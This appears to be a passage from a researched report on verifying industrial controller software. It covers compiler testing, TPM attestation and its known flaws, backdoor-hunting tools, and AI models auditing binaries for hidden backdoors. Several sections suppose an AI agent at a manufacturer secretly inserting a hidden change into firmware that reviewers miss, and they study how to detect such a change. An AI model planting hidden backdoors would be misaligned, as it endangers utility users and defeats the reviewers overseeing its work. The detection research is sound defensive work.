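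A compiler that corrupts its successors cannot enter such a chain if people have read the source at each step. But the trusted base includes more than the 357-byte seed. In 2023 the chain also needed an existing Linux kernel, a processor, and a driver program to run the first steps. The driver was about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times the size of the seed. The chain worked only on PC-type processors, with support planned for ARM and RISC-V, two other processor families common in embedded devices.

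Bootstrapping gives the user a new compiler with a known history, while DDC tests the manufacturer's existing binary. The methods work well together because a bootstrapped compiler makes a good T. The early stages of bootstrapping also use old programs such as GCC 2.95.3, whose original source predates AI coding, although developers have patched some of the others more recently.

De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira propose a method that needs no second compiler. It calculates one number from a program's source and another from its binary. If the numbers are equal, the binary contains all the statements in the source, in the same order, and no others. The user would have to trust the program that does the calculation, but not the compiler. So far the method works only for a small language resembling C. Even with a verified compiler, whose developers have proved that it translates correctly,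 the user still has to trust the compiler's own binary.

### PLC and embedded toolchains

Wheeler's page lists later work on DDC, including a project with the Go language and a thesis on cryptocurrency software, but nothing on a compiler for PLCs or embedded devices. A manufacturer may have run such a test without publishing it. GCC is the closest case, since many firmware developers use versions of it that produce code for small chips. But Wheeler tested only one build of an old version for ordinary PCs, and his result does not apply to the copy of GCC in a chip maker's development kit.

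The ladder logic compiler for the pump patch is almost certainly not written in ladder logic. If the manufacturer wrote it in C++, its parent is a C++ compiler, possibly another company's product, and the tester needs the source of both. But T only has to compile the language the parent is written in, so nobody would have to create a second ladder logic compiler.

A ladder logic compiler also never compiles a compiler, so it can't perpetuate a change as Thompson's did. But the C++ compiler could still insert the change each time the manufacturer builds a new version of the ladder logic compiler. Rebuilding with the same C++ compiler would not reveal this, but DDC could.

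The waterworks can't run the test because it has neither source. An outside laboratory could run it in confidence, as with firmware rebuilds, and Wheeler suggests publishing the hashes of the binaries that passed. Governments could also require access to a compiler's source before the compiler is used to develop critical software. The attempt with Fedora suggests that the manufacturer would have to keep detailed build records from the start, because even help from Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, did not make up for the missing records.

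With a published hash, the waterworks could check that its engineering station has the tested compiler. The hash would not cover the firmware and runtime on the PLC, which come from a different toolchain and determine what the compiled patch does when it runs.

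## Measured boot, attestation and whether the device runs the approved firmware

A pump controller in a waterworks may not be running the firmware its manufacturer released, even if the manufacturer has tested its compiler, had a laboratory rebuild the firmware and published the hash. Someone could have replaced the firmware in a warehouse, on a contractor's memory card or over the network. Measured boot and attestation let an operator check what firmware the device started. They can expose firmware that differs from the approved release, but not a hidden change within that release.

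### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot stops a device from running software that lacks a valid signature. At each step of startup, the software already running checks the signature on the next piece, and the device halts if the check fails. An operator learns fairly little from a successful start, because unless the device also blocks old versions, it will accept any release the manufacturer ever signed, including one with known flaws.

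During measured boot, the running software calculates the hash of the next piece of software, records it, and then starts that piece even if the hash is unrecognised. The hash is stored where later software can't rewrite it, usually in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own memory and keys.

In attestation, the device signs its measurements and sends them to a separate computer, called the verifier. The verifier compares them with reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce.

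If a thief signs altered firmware with the manufacturer's stolen key, secure boot accepts the firmware because the signature is valid. Attestation would still expose it, because its hash isn't on the verifier's list of approved hashes, unless the thief can also add to that list.

### How one register records a whole start-up

A TPM has a few registers for measurements, and software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register by this rule:

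new value = H(old value, H(component))

H is a hash function, and the comma means the two values are joined end to end. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) describes the same operation in its own boot software. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that later software can't remove a measurement, because a hash is one-way.

Suppose a PLC starts in three stages: a bootloader, an operating system and the runtime that executes the control logic. The register begins at zero.

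R₁ = H(0, H(bootloader))

R₂ = H(R₁, H(operating system))

R₃ = H(R₂, H(runtime))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye. In a toy version, extending the register means multiplying the old value by 7, adding the component's hash and keeping the last two digits.

| Stage | Approved hash | Register | Hash with altered operating system | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
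| Operating system | 26 | 13 | 27 | 14 |
| Runtime | 58 | 49 | 58 | 56 |

The runtime is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each one depends on everything before it. The bootloader recorded the altered operating system's hash before starting it, so that system ran too late to hide the change.

It can still record a false measurement of the runtime. In the toy version, it could record 51 instead of 58 and bring the register back to 49. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a value that restores the register in this way.

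A single register may combine thousands of measurements, so the device also keeps a log of each component and its hash. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how a verifier uses this log. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log and compares it with the signed value. If they differ, someone may have tampered with the log. Otherwise, the verifier can look up each hash to identify any unfamiliar component. By convention, measurements of code and settings go into separate registers, so that a new setting doesn't change the value for the code.

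The code that measures the bootloader runs first, so no earlier software can measure it. This code is the root of trust for measurement, and manufacturers may put it in read-only memory so that nobody can change it later. If someone does alter it, it can record 41 for any bootloader, and none of the later values can be trusted.

### From a signed report to a decision

When the waterworks requests a report from its PLC, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. If an intruder saved a good report last month and sends it again, the verifier will reject it because it contains last month's nonce.

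The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the measurements may be much older. A PLC that last restarted in March will answer a request in November by signing the measurements it took in March.

A compromised device might also pass off a healthy neighbour's report as its own. Fedorkow and colleagues counter this with two keys in each TPM. One identifies the device by its serial number and the other signs only reports. The manufacturer issues certificates that link both keys to the same device. This protection fails if someone moves the TPM from a genuine device to a counterfeit one, so the operator still has to protect the hardware physically.

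*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) names the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9334, which is what engineers usually call it. The right-hand column applies the roles to the waterworks.

| Role | What it does | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The pump's PLC |
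| Verifier | Compares the evidence with reference values | A server on the plant's management network |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The control-room system |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs honestly | The PLC's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Usually the manufacturer again |

The verifier and the relying party each apply rules set by their own owner. One organisation can hold several roles. The manufacturer typically provides both the assurance that the device's measurements are trustworthy and the values that count as good, so the operator depends on it for both.

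One example from Birkholz and colleagues is critical infrastructure in which physical equipment accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. A pump PLC, for instance, might accept new control logic only from an engineering station with a recent good attestation result.

The operator also has to decide what to do when a device fails attestation. An office can disconnect a suspicious laptop, but disconnecting the PLC that keeps the hydrants supplied may do more harm than letting it run while an engineer drives to the site, especially if the cause is a legitimate update that nobody added to the approved list. The attestation reports also need protection, because an attacker could use each device's firmware version to choose targets.

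### What a matching report establishes

If a report matches, the operator knows that when the device with this key last started, its boot software recorded a list of hashes, all of which belong to software on the verifier's list. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as assurance that software and configuration were "authentic and unmodified when the device started".

The operator would like to conclude that the controller is now running good firmware and nothing else. That takes several further premises:

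- The verifier's list contains only software without hidden changes.
- The device measured everything that can affect the pump before running it.
- The root of trust is sound and the signing key is secret.
- Nothing in memory has changed since the device started.

An adversarial author needs only one of these to be false.

### When the approved release contains the change

The list of reference values is the weakest premise for AI-written firmware. If an AI agent at the manufacturer writes a hidden change into the PLC's firmware and the reviewers miss it, the manufacturer will build the release, calculate its hash and publish that hash as the reference value. Even a flawless attestation system would then confirm that every controller in the waterworks is running the approved firmware, which includes the hidden change.

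The method's designers acknowledge this limit, which isn't a flaw in the method itself. Fedorkow and colleagues write that insider attacks on source code and build systems are "particularly hard to spot", and they leave it to the owner to decide whether software is right for the job. Juniper Networks' own ScreenOS releases contained the altered code, so its firewalls' measurements would have matched its reference values. Orion's measurements would likewise have matched those from SolarWinds.

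The operator could take the reference value from an independent rebuild instead of from the manufacturer, but a change in the source code would still pass attestation.

The operator also has to keep the list short. A manufacturer may have signed dozens of versions, and a verifier that accepts all of them won't detect when someone reinstalls an old one with a known flaw. Older security chips can also be a problem. The previous generation, TPM 1.2, uses only the hash function SHA-1, and researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore recommend TPM 2.0.

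Attestation is more useful for establishing when a change entered the firmware. In the Newag affair, it is still unsettled whether the locks were in the company's source code or added later. Comparing signed measurements from the day of delivery with the hash of Newag's release could have narrowed this down. A match would have meant that the locks were already in the release or were added after delivery, and a second report taken before the first failure could have shown which.

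### Software that nobody measures

A PLC is rarely a single computer. The main processor may share a cabinet with communication cards, input and output modules and motor drives, many of which have their own processors and firmware. Altered firmware in an output module could keep the pump running after the main processor sent a stop command, and the main processor's attestation report would still match the approved firmware.

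Birkholz and colleagues call such equipment a composite device. In their example, a large router has several cards that each produce evidence, and a main card collects the evidence and passes it to the verifier. This works only if every card can measure itself and sign the result. Fedorkow and colleagues don't cover devices that a customer assembles from several vendors' parts, because these need extra coordination, and many control cabinets are built this way.

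Control logic is also easy to miss, because engineers load it after the manufacturer has finished the firmware and often replace it while the device stays in service. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a further layer in which the operating system measures an application, so the chain of measurements can include control logic if the manufacturer builds that layer. Some controllers store control logic as bytecode, which the processor treats as data, so a system that measures only machine code would skip it. The pump's 120-second delay may be a stored number, which would also need measuring.

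If a controller's firmware supports attestation, the attestation report might cover the bootloader and operating system but not the ladder logic that runs the pump. An operator evaluating a controller should therefore ask for a list of what is measured.

If the controller does measure its control logic, the waterworks can supply the reference value, because it has the file its engineer approved. A signed report from inside the controller would have been much harder for Stuxnet to falsify than the readings it altered on infected engineering stations. But the waterworks would have to update its list of reference values after every legitimate change to the logic, and anyone who can edit the list can approve a hidden change.

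### Flaws in the root of trust

In January 2023, researchers at Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in the S7-1500, a widely used family of Siemens controllers. According to INCIBE's vulnerability entry *CVE-2022-38773* (2023), the affected devices have no unchangeable root of trust in hardware, so they can't validate the code they load. Someone with physical access could replace the software they boot from. The Hacker News' *Siemens PLC Hacking* (2023) reported that more than 100 models were susceptible.

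Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* describes the flaws as unpatchable and says attackers could bypass all the protected boot features and produce firmware that every S7-1500 processor module would start.

Siemens rated the severity at only 4.6 out of 10 because an attacker has to tamper with the device itself. It plans no fix for the affected hardware and advises customers to restrict access, for example with locked cabinets. Instead, it is releasing new hardware with a different secure boot mechanism. By January 2025, Siemens had listed 38 such new versions of S7-1500 processor modules in its advisory, including F-series safety controllers, and said more were coming.

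The finding concerned secure boot, but attestation built on the same hardware would have had the same weakness. Anyone who can replace the first code a device runs can make it record the hashes of the approved software even when the device runs something else. A locked cabinet protects fairly well against a burglar at the waterworks, but less well against a compromised supplier or a maintenance contractor, who may handle the controller before anyone locks it away.

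Attestation keys can also be stolen. In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*) extracted them from Intel server processors that have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the computer's owner. The attack required physical access and less than $1,000 worth of equipment, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The servers were fully up to date, and Intel's own system rated them as trustworthy. With the keys, the researchers could sign any attestation report, including reports for software running without any protection.

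They also extracted signing keys from software running inside the protected area of AMD's newest server processors. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel also considers them out of scope, and has indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption the researchers exploited.

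PLCs don't normally contain these server chips, so the attack provides little evidence of how easily someone could extract a key from a controller. But it shows that attestation fails completely once a key leaks, because an attacker can forge a report with a valid signature and a fresh nonce, and the verifier can't tell it from a real one.

An operator that owns all its devices can choose to trust only those devices, a defence that public services often lack. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure, and Birkholz and colleagues likewise describe a verifier that trusts individual devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made. A waterworks with 40 controllers could register each one's key on delivery. It would then reject reports signed with a key stolen from another customer's controller.

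### What can change after start-up

PLCs can run for months or years between restarts, and the measurements taken at start-up don't cover what happens to the software in memory during that time. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous memory checking out of scope because it makes the problem considerably larger.

One response is to measure the program again on request. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 published methods for attesting groups of devices. Thirty-four measure only program memory, which stores the instructions. Of the other six, four also cover or specifically target data memory, which would hold a value such as the 120-second delay while the program runs. Only one follows the order in which instructions execute.

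The order in which instructions run matters because an intruder can misuse a program without changing any of it. Suppose a pump program reads the tank's level, checks whether the tank is full and then starts or stops the motor. A memory error might let an intruder make the processor jump from reading the level straight to starting the motor. The program's hash would still be correct because every instruction is still in place.

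In control-flow attestation, the device logs the jumps the program makes and signs the log together with the program's hash. A verifier with a copy of the program can then compare the log with it and see that the program contains no route that leads directly from reading the level to starting the motor.

Control-flow attestation is less helpful against a hidden change in the program itself. If the approved program contains a branch that overfills the tank in rare circumstances, taking that branch is a legitimate path. But an adversarial author may prefer to plant what looks like an ordinary memory error, for an accomplice to exploit later. Control-flow attestation could detect that exploit even if the reviewers had missed the error.

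Storing and sending the logs is hard for small devices. Early designs reduced the whole path to a single hash, which is quick to send, but the verifier must work out which path produced it, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Later designs send the full log, which can overwhelm a small chip's memory and network connection. *SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) lets the verifier name sequences it expects to see often. The device replaces each one with a short symbol and records everything else in full. In several tests, this cut storage and transmission about tenfold without losing information.

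The idea should suit a PLC, which repeats nearly the same loop all day. It might also help expose hidden branches, because a path that the program had never taken before would appear in the log at full length. But someone would have to notice the entry and investigate it, and by then the branch might already have caused harm, such as an overflowing tank.

A compromised device can also stop sending logs, so the verifier can detect a problem but not identify it. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) solves this on ordinary microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, a TEE for small chips. The protected part of the chip measures the program, locks it against changes and starts it. When the program finishes, the log is full or a time limit expires, the protected part takes over and sends a report. It keeps control until the verifier replies, and if the verifier has found an attack, it can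 wipe the memory, install an update or shut the device down.

The program does nothing while it waits. That is acceptable for a sensor that takes a reading on request, the kind of use the researchers had in mind. In a PLC, though, a long wait would probably trip the watchdog timer, so a broken network cable could stop the pump.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) deals with a similar conflict in proofs of execution, which show that a particular function ran correctly on a particular device and produced a particular output. Such a proof could assure the waterworks that a level reading came from the approved code and not from malware that had invented a plausible number. Earlier systems had to run the function without interruption to keep other software from interfering, which makes them unsuitable for devices that must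 respond to several things on time.

Their system, PEARTS, allows interruptions but monitors for interference. It protects the function's code and data while other tasks run, and ensures that the function resumes where it stopped. It also reports when each interruption occurred and how long it lasted, because malware could do damage just by delaying the function. PEARTS runs alongside an unmodified version of FreeRTOS, a common real-time operating system, and its security doesn't depend on FreeRTOS being trustworthy. The researchers describe the overhead as modest.

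PEARTS is designed for single-core microcontrollers with dozens of kilobytes of memory, which are closer to a smart sensor than to a large PLC. Its proof also begins only when the device turns a physical signal into a number. If a float switch is stuck, PEARTS will still prove that the approved code read it correctly, even though the reading may be wrong.

### Attestation within a PLC's control cycle

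In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on OpenPLC, open-source PLC software that runs on ordinary small computers. They reasoned that PLCs stay in service for decades, so today's signatures may have to withstand future quantum computers. Signatures designed for that are slow. In an earlier study of OpenPLC, one type took up 88 to 99 percent of the time for each attestation.

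With AMORT-V1, the PLC adds a short authentication code to each report instead of signing every one. It calculates the code with a key it shares with a central server, which collects the reports and signs them in batches called checkpoints. With batches of 4,096 reports, this reduced the server's work per report by a factor of 878 when the server also had to save its records to disk.

A server that shares a key with a PLC could forge that PLC's reports. Each PLC therefore adds a second code, made with a key that it keeps secret until the server has signed the batch. An auditor can then use that key to confirm that the report came from the PLC, and the server can no longer alter the report.

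Batching also delays the discovery of missing reports. If a batch contains k reports and the server receives r reports per second, a missing report can go unnoticed for up to k/r seconds. With batches of 4,096 reports, the maximum delay is less than half a second for 10,000 controllers that each report once a second, but about 68 minutes for a single controller.

The protocol fitted easily into a PLC's schedule. Das and colleagues ran 210,000 control cycles in seven configurations, and the controller never missed the 10-millisecond deadline. The slowest response took 0.317 milliseconds. The server's processing time per report kept falling as the number of controller identities grew, to about 6 microseconds at 10,000. However, those identities were entries that one small computer processed, and the testbed had only five physical devices acting as attesters.

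However, measuring the software is harder than producing the report. The timing tests used a small stored summary of the software's state. When the researchers hashed the complete OpenPLC installation, with 6,239 files and 355 megabytes, it took 392 milliseconds (39 control cycles) if the files were already in fast memory and 8.35 seconds (835 cycles) if they weren't. A PLC could hash the files in the background or hash only what has changed, but then the report depends on software that tracks changes correctly.

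The threat model also excludes a compromised measuring program and any attack on memory after the measurement. Das and colleagues state that AMORT-V1 doesn't guarantee that the reported state is correct. Their results make it plausible that a large utility could handle frequent reports from thousands of controllers. They are much weaker evidence that a report would expose an adversarial code author, who could target the measuring program or get a hidden change approved before the first measurement.

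### Which controllers can attest

Much of this work assumes hardware that an installed controller may not have. Fedorkow and colleagues wrote their procedure for routers, switches and firewalls, and it requires a TPM or an equivalent chip. TRACES and PEARTS need a processor with TrustZone-M. Siemens' advisory lists the S7-1500 models with the new secure boot but not how many are in use. Secure boot alone also doesn't mean that a controller can send a signed report to a verifier.

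An operator therefore has to go through its own inventory and find out whether each controller model can attest. Until the plant replaces those that can't, its best option may be to attest the equipment around them. The engineering station is an ordinary computer and may well have a TPM, as may the network switches. A good report from the station is evidence that it started with approved software on the day it loaded the pump patch, but only indirect evidence about the PLC, whose own firmware remains unchecked.

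## Reading and testing code for hidden behaviour

Rebuilding the pump patch, testing its compiler and attesting the controller can together show that the pump runs the code somebody wrote, but not that the code is acceptable. To judge that, somebody has to read the code or run it and watch what happens.

### What human reviewers miss

A skilled author can write harmful code that looks fine to other programmers. The Underhanded C Contest rewarded people for doing this in C, a language common in firmware. Entrants wrote short, readable programs that secretly did something wrong, such as miscounting votes. Åkesson, who won in 2015, adds in *Faking Fissile Material* that the programmer should be able to plausibly explain the covert behaviour away as a bug.

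The 2015 challenge was about checking compliance with a nuclear disarmament treaty. According to The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* (2016), entrants wrote a function that compared readings from a warhead scanner with another set of data and reported whether the two matched within a given threshold. A safety controller makes a similar comparison when it checks a tank's level against a limit, so even a few lines of control logic can be hard to review. But the contest picked out the best entry, so it can't show how often reviewers would miss a typical one.

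In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota describe trying to test real reviewers by sending three patches to the Linux kernel's developers from an anonymous email account. Each patch changed fewer than five lines and seemed to fix a genuine minor problem, but also introduced a memory error that an attacker might be able to exploit. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program). According to the paper, as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, Wu and Lu revealed the error and supplied a correct patch, so no flawed patch entered the kernel.

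The paper's catch rates come instead from past kernel patches, dated January 2015 to August 2020, that had introduced the same type of error, presumably by accident. Wu and Lu took the errors that maintainers caught in review and those that got through and came to light later, and calculated the share caught in review. The rate was 56.6 percent for a baseline group and 19.4 percent for errors involving tasks that run at the same time, which make a program much harder to follow. The true rates are probably lower, because some errors that got through are still undiscovered, and the rates for deliberate changes may be lower still.

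The experiment itself gives much weaker evidence. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a later report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not always because they had noticed the flaw. This weakens the paper's claim to have shown that the method was practical. Three patches are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate.

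The study's ethics drew even stronger objections. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human research because it examined a process and not individuals. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics told the conference's chairs that the developers were human subjects. A kernel maintainer banned the university from contributing in April 2021. The researchers apologised for not obtaining permission, as Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List* reported, and withdrew the paper. The university called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). Linux's advisory board had to review every earlier kernel change that the researchers were known to have contributed,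 according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

The researchers had feared that asking for permission would put the reviewers on their guard. A utility or manufacturer can avoid that problem in its own organisation. Managers can agree to plant harmless changes in a test system at some point during the year, tell the reviewers this will happen, and keep the dates secret. This would also test the operator's own reviewers on the kind of code they read at work.

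### A million tests and one trigger

Testing has an advantage over reading, since it doesn't matter how innocent the code looks if the pump visibly overruns. But the test has to make it overrun. Suppose the hidden change acts only when a 32-bit input has one particular value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the chance that a million random tests include the right one is

1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.02 percent.

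Testers would need about three billion tests for an even chance of hitting the value. On a controller that accepts a new input every 10 milliseconds, those tests would take eleven months.

Accidental faults are usually easier to find by testing, because they tend to affect a whole range of inputs, such as every level above 85 percent. A trigger can also be something a tester would not think to vary, such as the date that locked one of the Impuls trains. Because a PLC stores values from one cycle to the next, its response can depend on the order in which inputs arrive, which raises the number of cases far beyond 4.3 billion.

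### Fuzzing and coverage

Fuzzing is automated testing with huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Modern fuzzers monitor which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and varies it further, gradually reaching code deeper in the program.

A fuzzer can find some triggers much more easily by splitting a comparison with a 32-bit value into four comparisons of one byte each. A byte has only 256 possible values, and the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is correct, keep it and move on to the next. In the ideal case it needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses on average instead of billions.

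Most fuzzers look for crashes, and a well-written hidden function doesn't crash, so a fuzzer can run it without detecting it. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing a program's reactions to similar inputs. Wrong passwords, for example, should all produce much the same reaction, so one that makes the program start running commands is suspicious. ROSA detects such differences from the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

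The researchers tested ROSA on 17 programs with backdoors, seven of them real and ten made by the researchers, with ten eight-hour runs on each program. It found every backdoor in at least some runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to inspect about seven suspicious behaviours per program, at roughly two minutes each. Twenty-four runs failed, all because the fuzzer never hit the trigger. ROSA missed one backdoor, in a Belkin router, until the researchers gave the fuzzer better starting inputs, and then found it in seven runs out of ten.

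A trigger that depends on cryptography, as in xz, is still very hard to find by fuzzing. A nearly correct key produces the same response as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer gets no feedback to guide its next inputs.

A later tool, Lily, checks each new version of a program against the previous one. It raises an alarm only if the new version does something that the old one did not do with the same input and that is unusual for the new version. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) tested Lily with a limit of ten minutes per change. It caught the backdoor in 90 percent of runs on single changes and 83 percent of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2 percent of runs on clean changes and 4.3 percent of runs on clean releases. In one release, the reviewer had about 11 lines to look at instead of 2.1 million changed lines.

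Lily reached only about 32 percent of the changed lines on average, mostly because the projects' own test set-ups did not run the rest. Kokkonis and colleagues say it offers no hard guarantee. When they simulated an attacker who had corrupted Lily's record of normal behaviour, detection fell to about half. A stricter mode reversed this drop but raised false alarms on releases to 18 percent.

Coverage figures, such as that 32 percent, measure how much of a program the tests have run. They are most useful for identifying code that no test reached, so that a reviewer can read it. High coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a PLC runs most of its program in every cycle. A rung that compares an input with a secret value may count as covered after one cycle, even though the comparison has never been true. A better measure for control logic is whether the tests have made every condition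 both true and false.

ROSA and Lily would also need a different alarm for the pump, because both look for unusual requests to an operating system, and a pump that overruns receives the same "on" signal as in normal operation. The waterworks could instead connect the program to a simulated tank and flag every run in which the water passes the full mark. That would detect an overflow however the author had hidden its cause, but only if a test activated the trigger and somebody had thought to simulate the tank.

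### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly report, for every other program, whether it will ever overfill the tank. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

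A programmer can add an instruction that overfills the tank to the end of any calculation that has nothing to do with pumps. The combined program overfills the tank only if the calculation finishes. A perfect overfill detector would therefore be able to determine whether any calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that, so no such detector can exist.

The theorem rules out only a single method that is always right, always answers and works on every program, so software can still be checked for hidden behaviour if a tool gives up one of these requirements. The tool can answer "don't know", reject some harmless programs to be sure of rejecting all the harmful ones, or prove things about one particular program, as formal verification does. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction.

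Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover a PLC either, because it assumes unlimited memory. A device with finite memory has a finite number of states, which a computer could in principle work through. In practice there can be far too many, since even 100 bytes of memory can be in more than 10²⁴⁰ states. But control logic written in a restricted style, with few stored values and simple loops, can be small enough for a tool to check completely.

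Defining hidden behaviour is a further difficulty, which no theorem about computation addresses. "Overfills the tank" is a precise property, but "contains behaviour that nobody asked for" becomes precise only once somebody has written down what they asked for.

### AI reviewers and compiled code

Like a human reviewer, an AI model can read code without being given a precise property to check, and it can read far more of it. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested this on compiled programs in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. The software company Quesma developed their benchmark, BinaryAudit, with Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers who analysed the Newag trains.

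The team took open-source network programs, such as web servers, and added backdoors by hand. They then compiled the programs and removed the names that help people navigate a binary. An AI agent received only the binary and standard analysis tools. In most tasks, it had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the exact location of the function containing it. The team also included clean binaries to measure false alarms. A skilled human analyst could find backdoors of this kind relatively easily.

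Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best detection rate, 49 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised false alarms on 17 percent of clean programs. One version of GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 46 percent with no false alarms. Across models, the false alarm rate was 28 percent. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro described in detail a way to run commands through a program's settings, but the source code contained no such mechanism.

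The most instructive failure was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. The team had added seven lines that ran any command contained in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and saw that it ran commands, but assumed it was dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts and didn't check where the commands came from. The model had the decisive evidence but explained it as innocent, as someone disguising a hidden change would hope.

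### How many alarms are true

False alarms matter more than they seem to because hidden changes are rare, though nobody knows how rare. Suppose that one update in 10,000 contains a hidden change, and that a reviewer with Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection and false-alarm rates examines ten million updates. The reviewer finds 490 of the 1,000 hidden changes. It also raises an alarm on 17 percent of the 9,999,000 clean updates, or about 1.7 million, so only about one alarm in 3,500 is true.

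The table shows the same calculation for Lily and for a reviewer with a false alarm rate below 0.001 percent, the target Grabowski and colleagues suggest.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on binaries | 49% | 17% | 490 | 1,699,830 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Lily on releases | 83% | 4.3% | 830 | 429,957 | 1 in 520 |
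| Lily on single changes | 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 19,998 | 1 in 23 |
| Same detection as Gemini 3.1 Pro, target false alarm rate | 49% | 0.001% | 490 | 100 | 5 in 6 |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. If Gemini 3.1 Pro found every hidden change but still flagged 17 percent of clean updates, only one in 1,700 of its alarms would be correct.

GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms, but the benchmark is too small to establish that its false alarm rate is close to zero. GPT-5.2 would have to check about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm for a tester to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.001 percent.

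A single waterworks that installs 20 updates a year would get three or four false alarms a year at a false alarm rate of 17 percent. It could investigate them if each took an afternoon, but a thorough analysis can take far longer, as it did with the Newag trains. If one update in 10,000 contained a hidden change, the waterworks would wait 500 years on average to receive one, and its staff would probably have stopped taking the alarms seriously long before then. A clean result would only reduce the chance of a hidden change from one in 10,000 to about one in 16,000.

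### Results from late 2026

Newer models have since replaced those at the top of BinaryAudit's table. The best recent evidence on code like a controller's comes from the security company Forescout. In November 2026 it published the results of a search for accidental flaws in ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Industrial equipment uses these stacks widely. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three of its product lines.

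Forescout's researchers wrote 32 rules based on flaws they had found in earlier work. Scanners used the rules to mark suspicious code, and agents running on Claude models examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. The system then tried to trigger each flaw by running the software. It produced 312 distinct candidates. Testing and review confirmed 99, of which 66 were previously unknown. Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total.

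Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that the work took 90 hours, compared with an estimated nine months by hand. Pogorelec notes that about 80 of those hours were spent on validation, and that the total excludes the work of building the system.

Nearly a third of Forescout's candidates were real flaws, far more than one in 3,500. This is partly because the system tested its candidates, but accidental flaws are also common in such software. A much smaller share would be real if the system were looking for something that only one program in 10,000 contains.

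*AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the system rediscovered only 40 percent of the flaws researchers already knew about in these stacks, which is the closest figure to a detection rate. Working from binaries cost about six times as much as working from source and took twice as long. An operator who can get the source from a supplier, even under a confidentiality agreement, therefore gets a much cheaper review.

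Other companies report better results. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of more than 100 specialised agents, running on several models, that look for flaws, debate them and try to prove that they are exploitable. The system found all 21 flaws planted for a test, with no false positives, and helped researchers find 16 new ones in Windows. The test result is strong, but a system that detects only around 87 percent of such flaws could also find all 21 by chance, and planted flaws may be easier to find than those an adversarial author would write.

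Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports that an internal research model helped find a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The flawed code had been public for 18 years. The finding suggests that AI reviewers now notice flaws in firmware that human reviewers have long overlooked, though one success doesn't show how many others the model missed.

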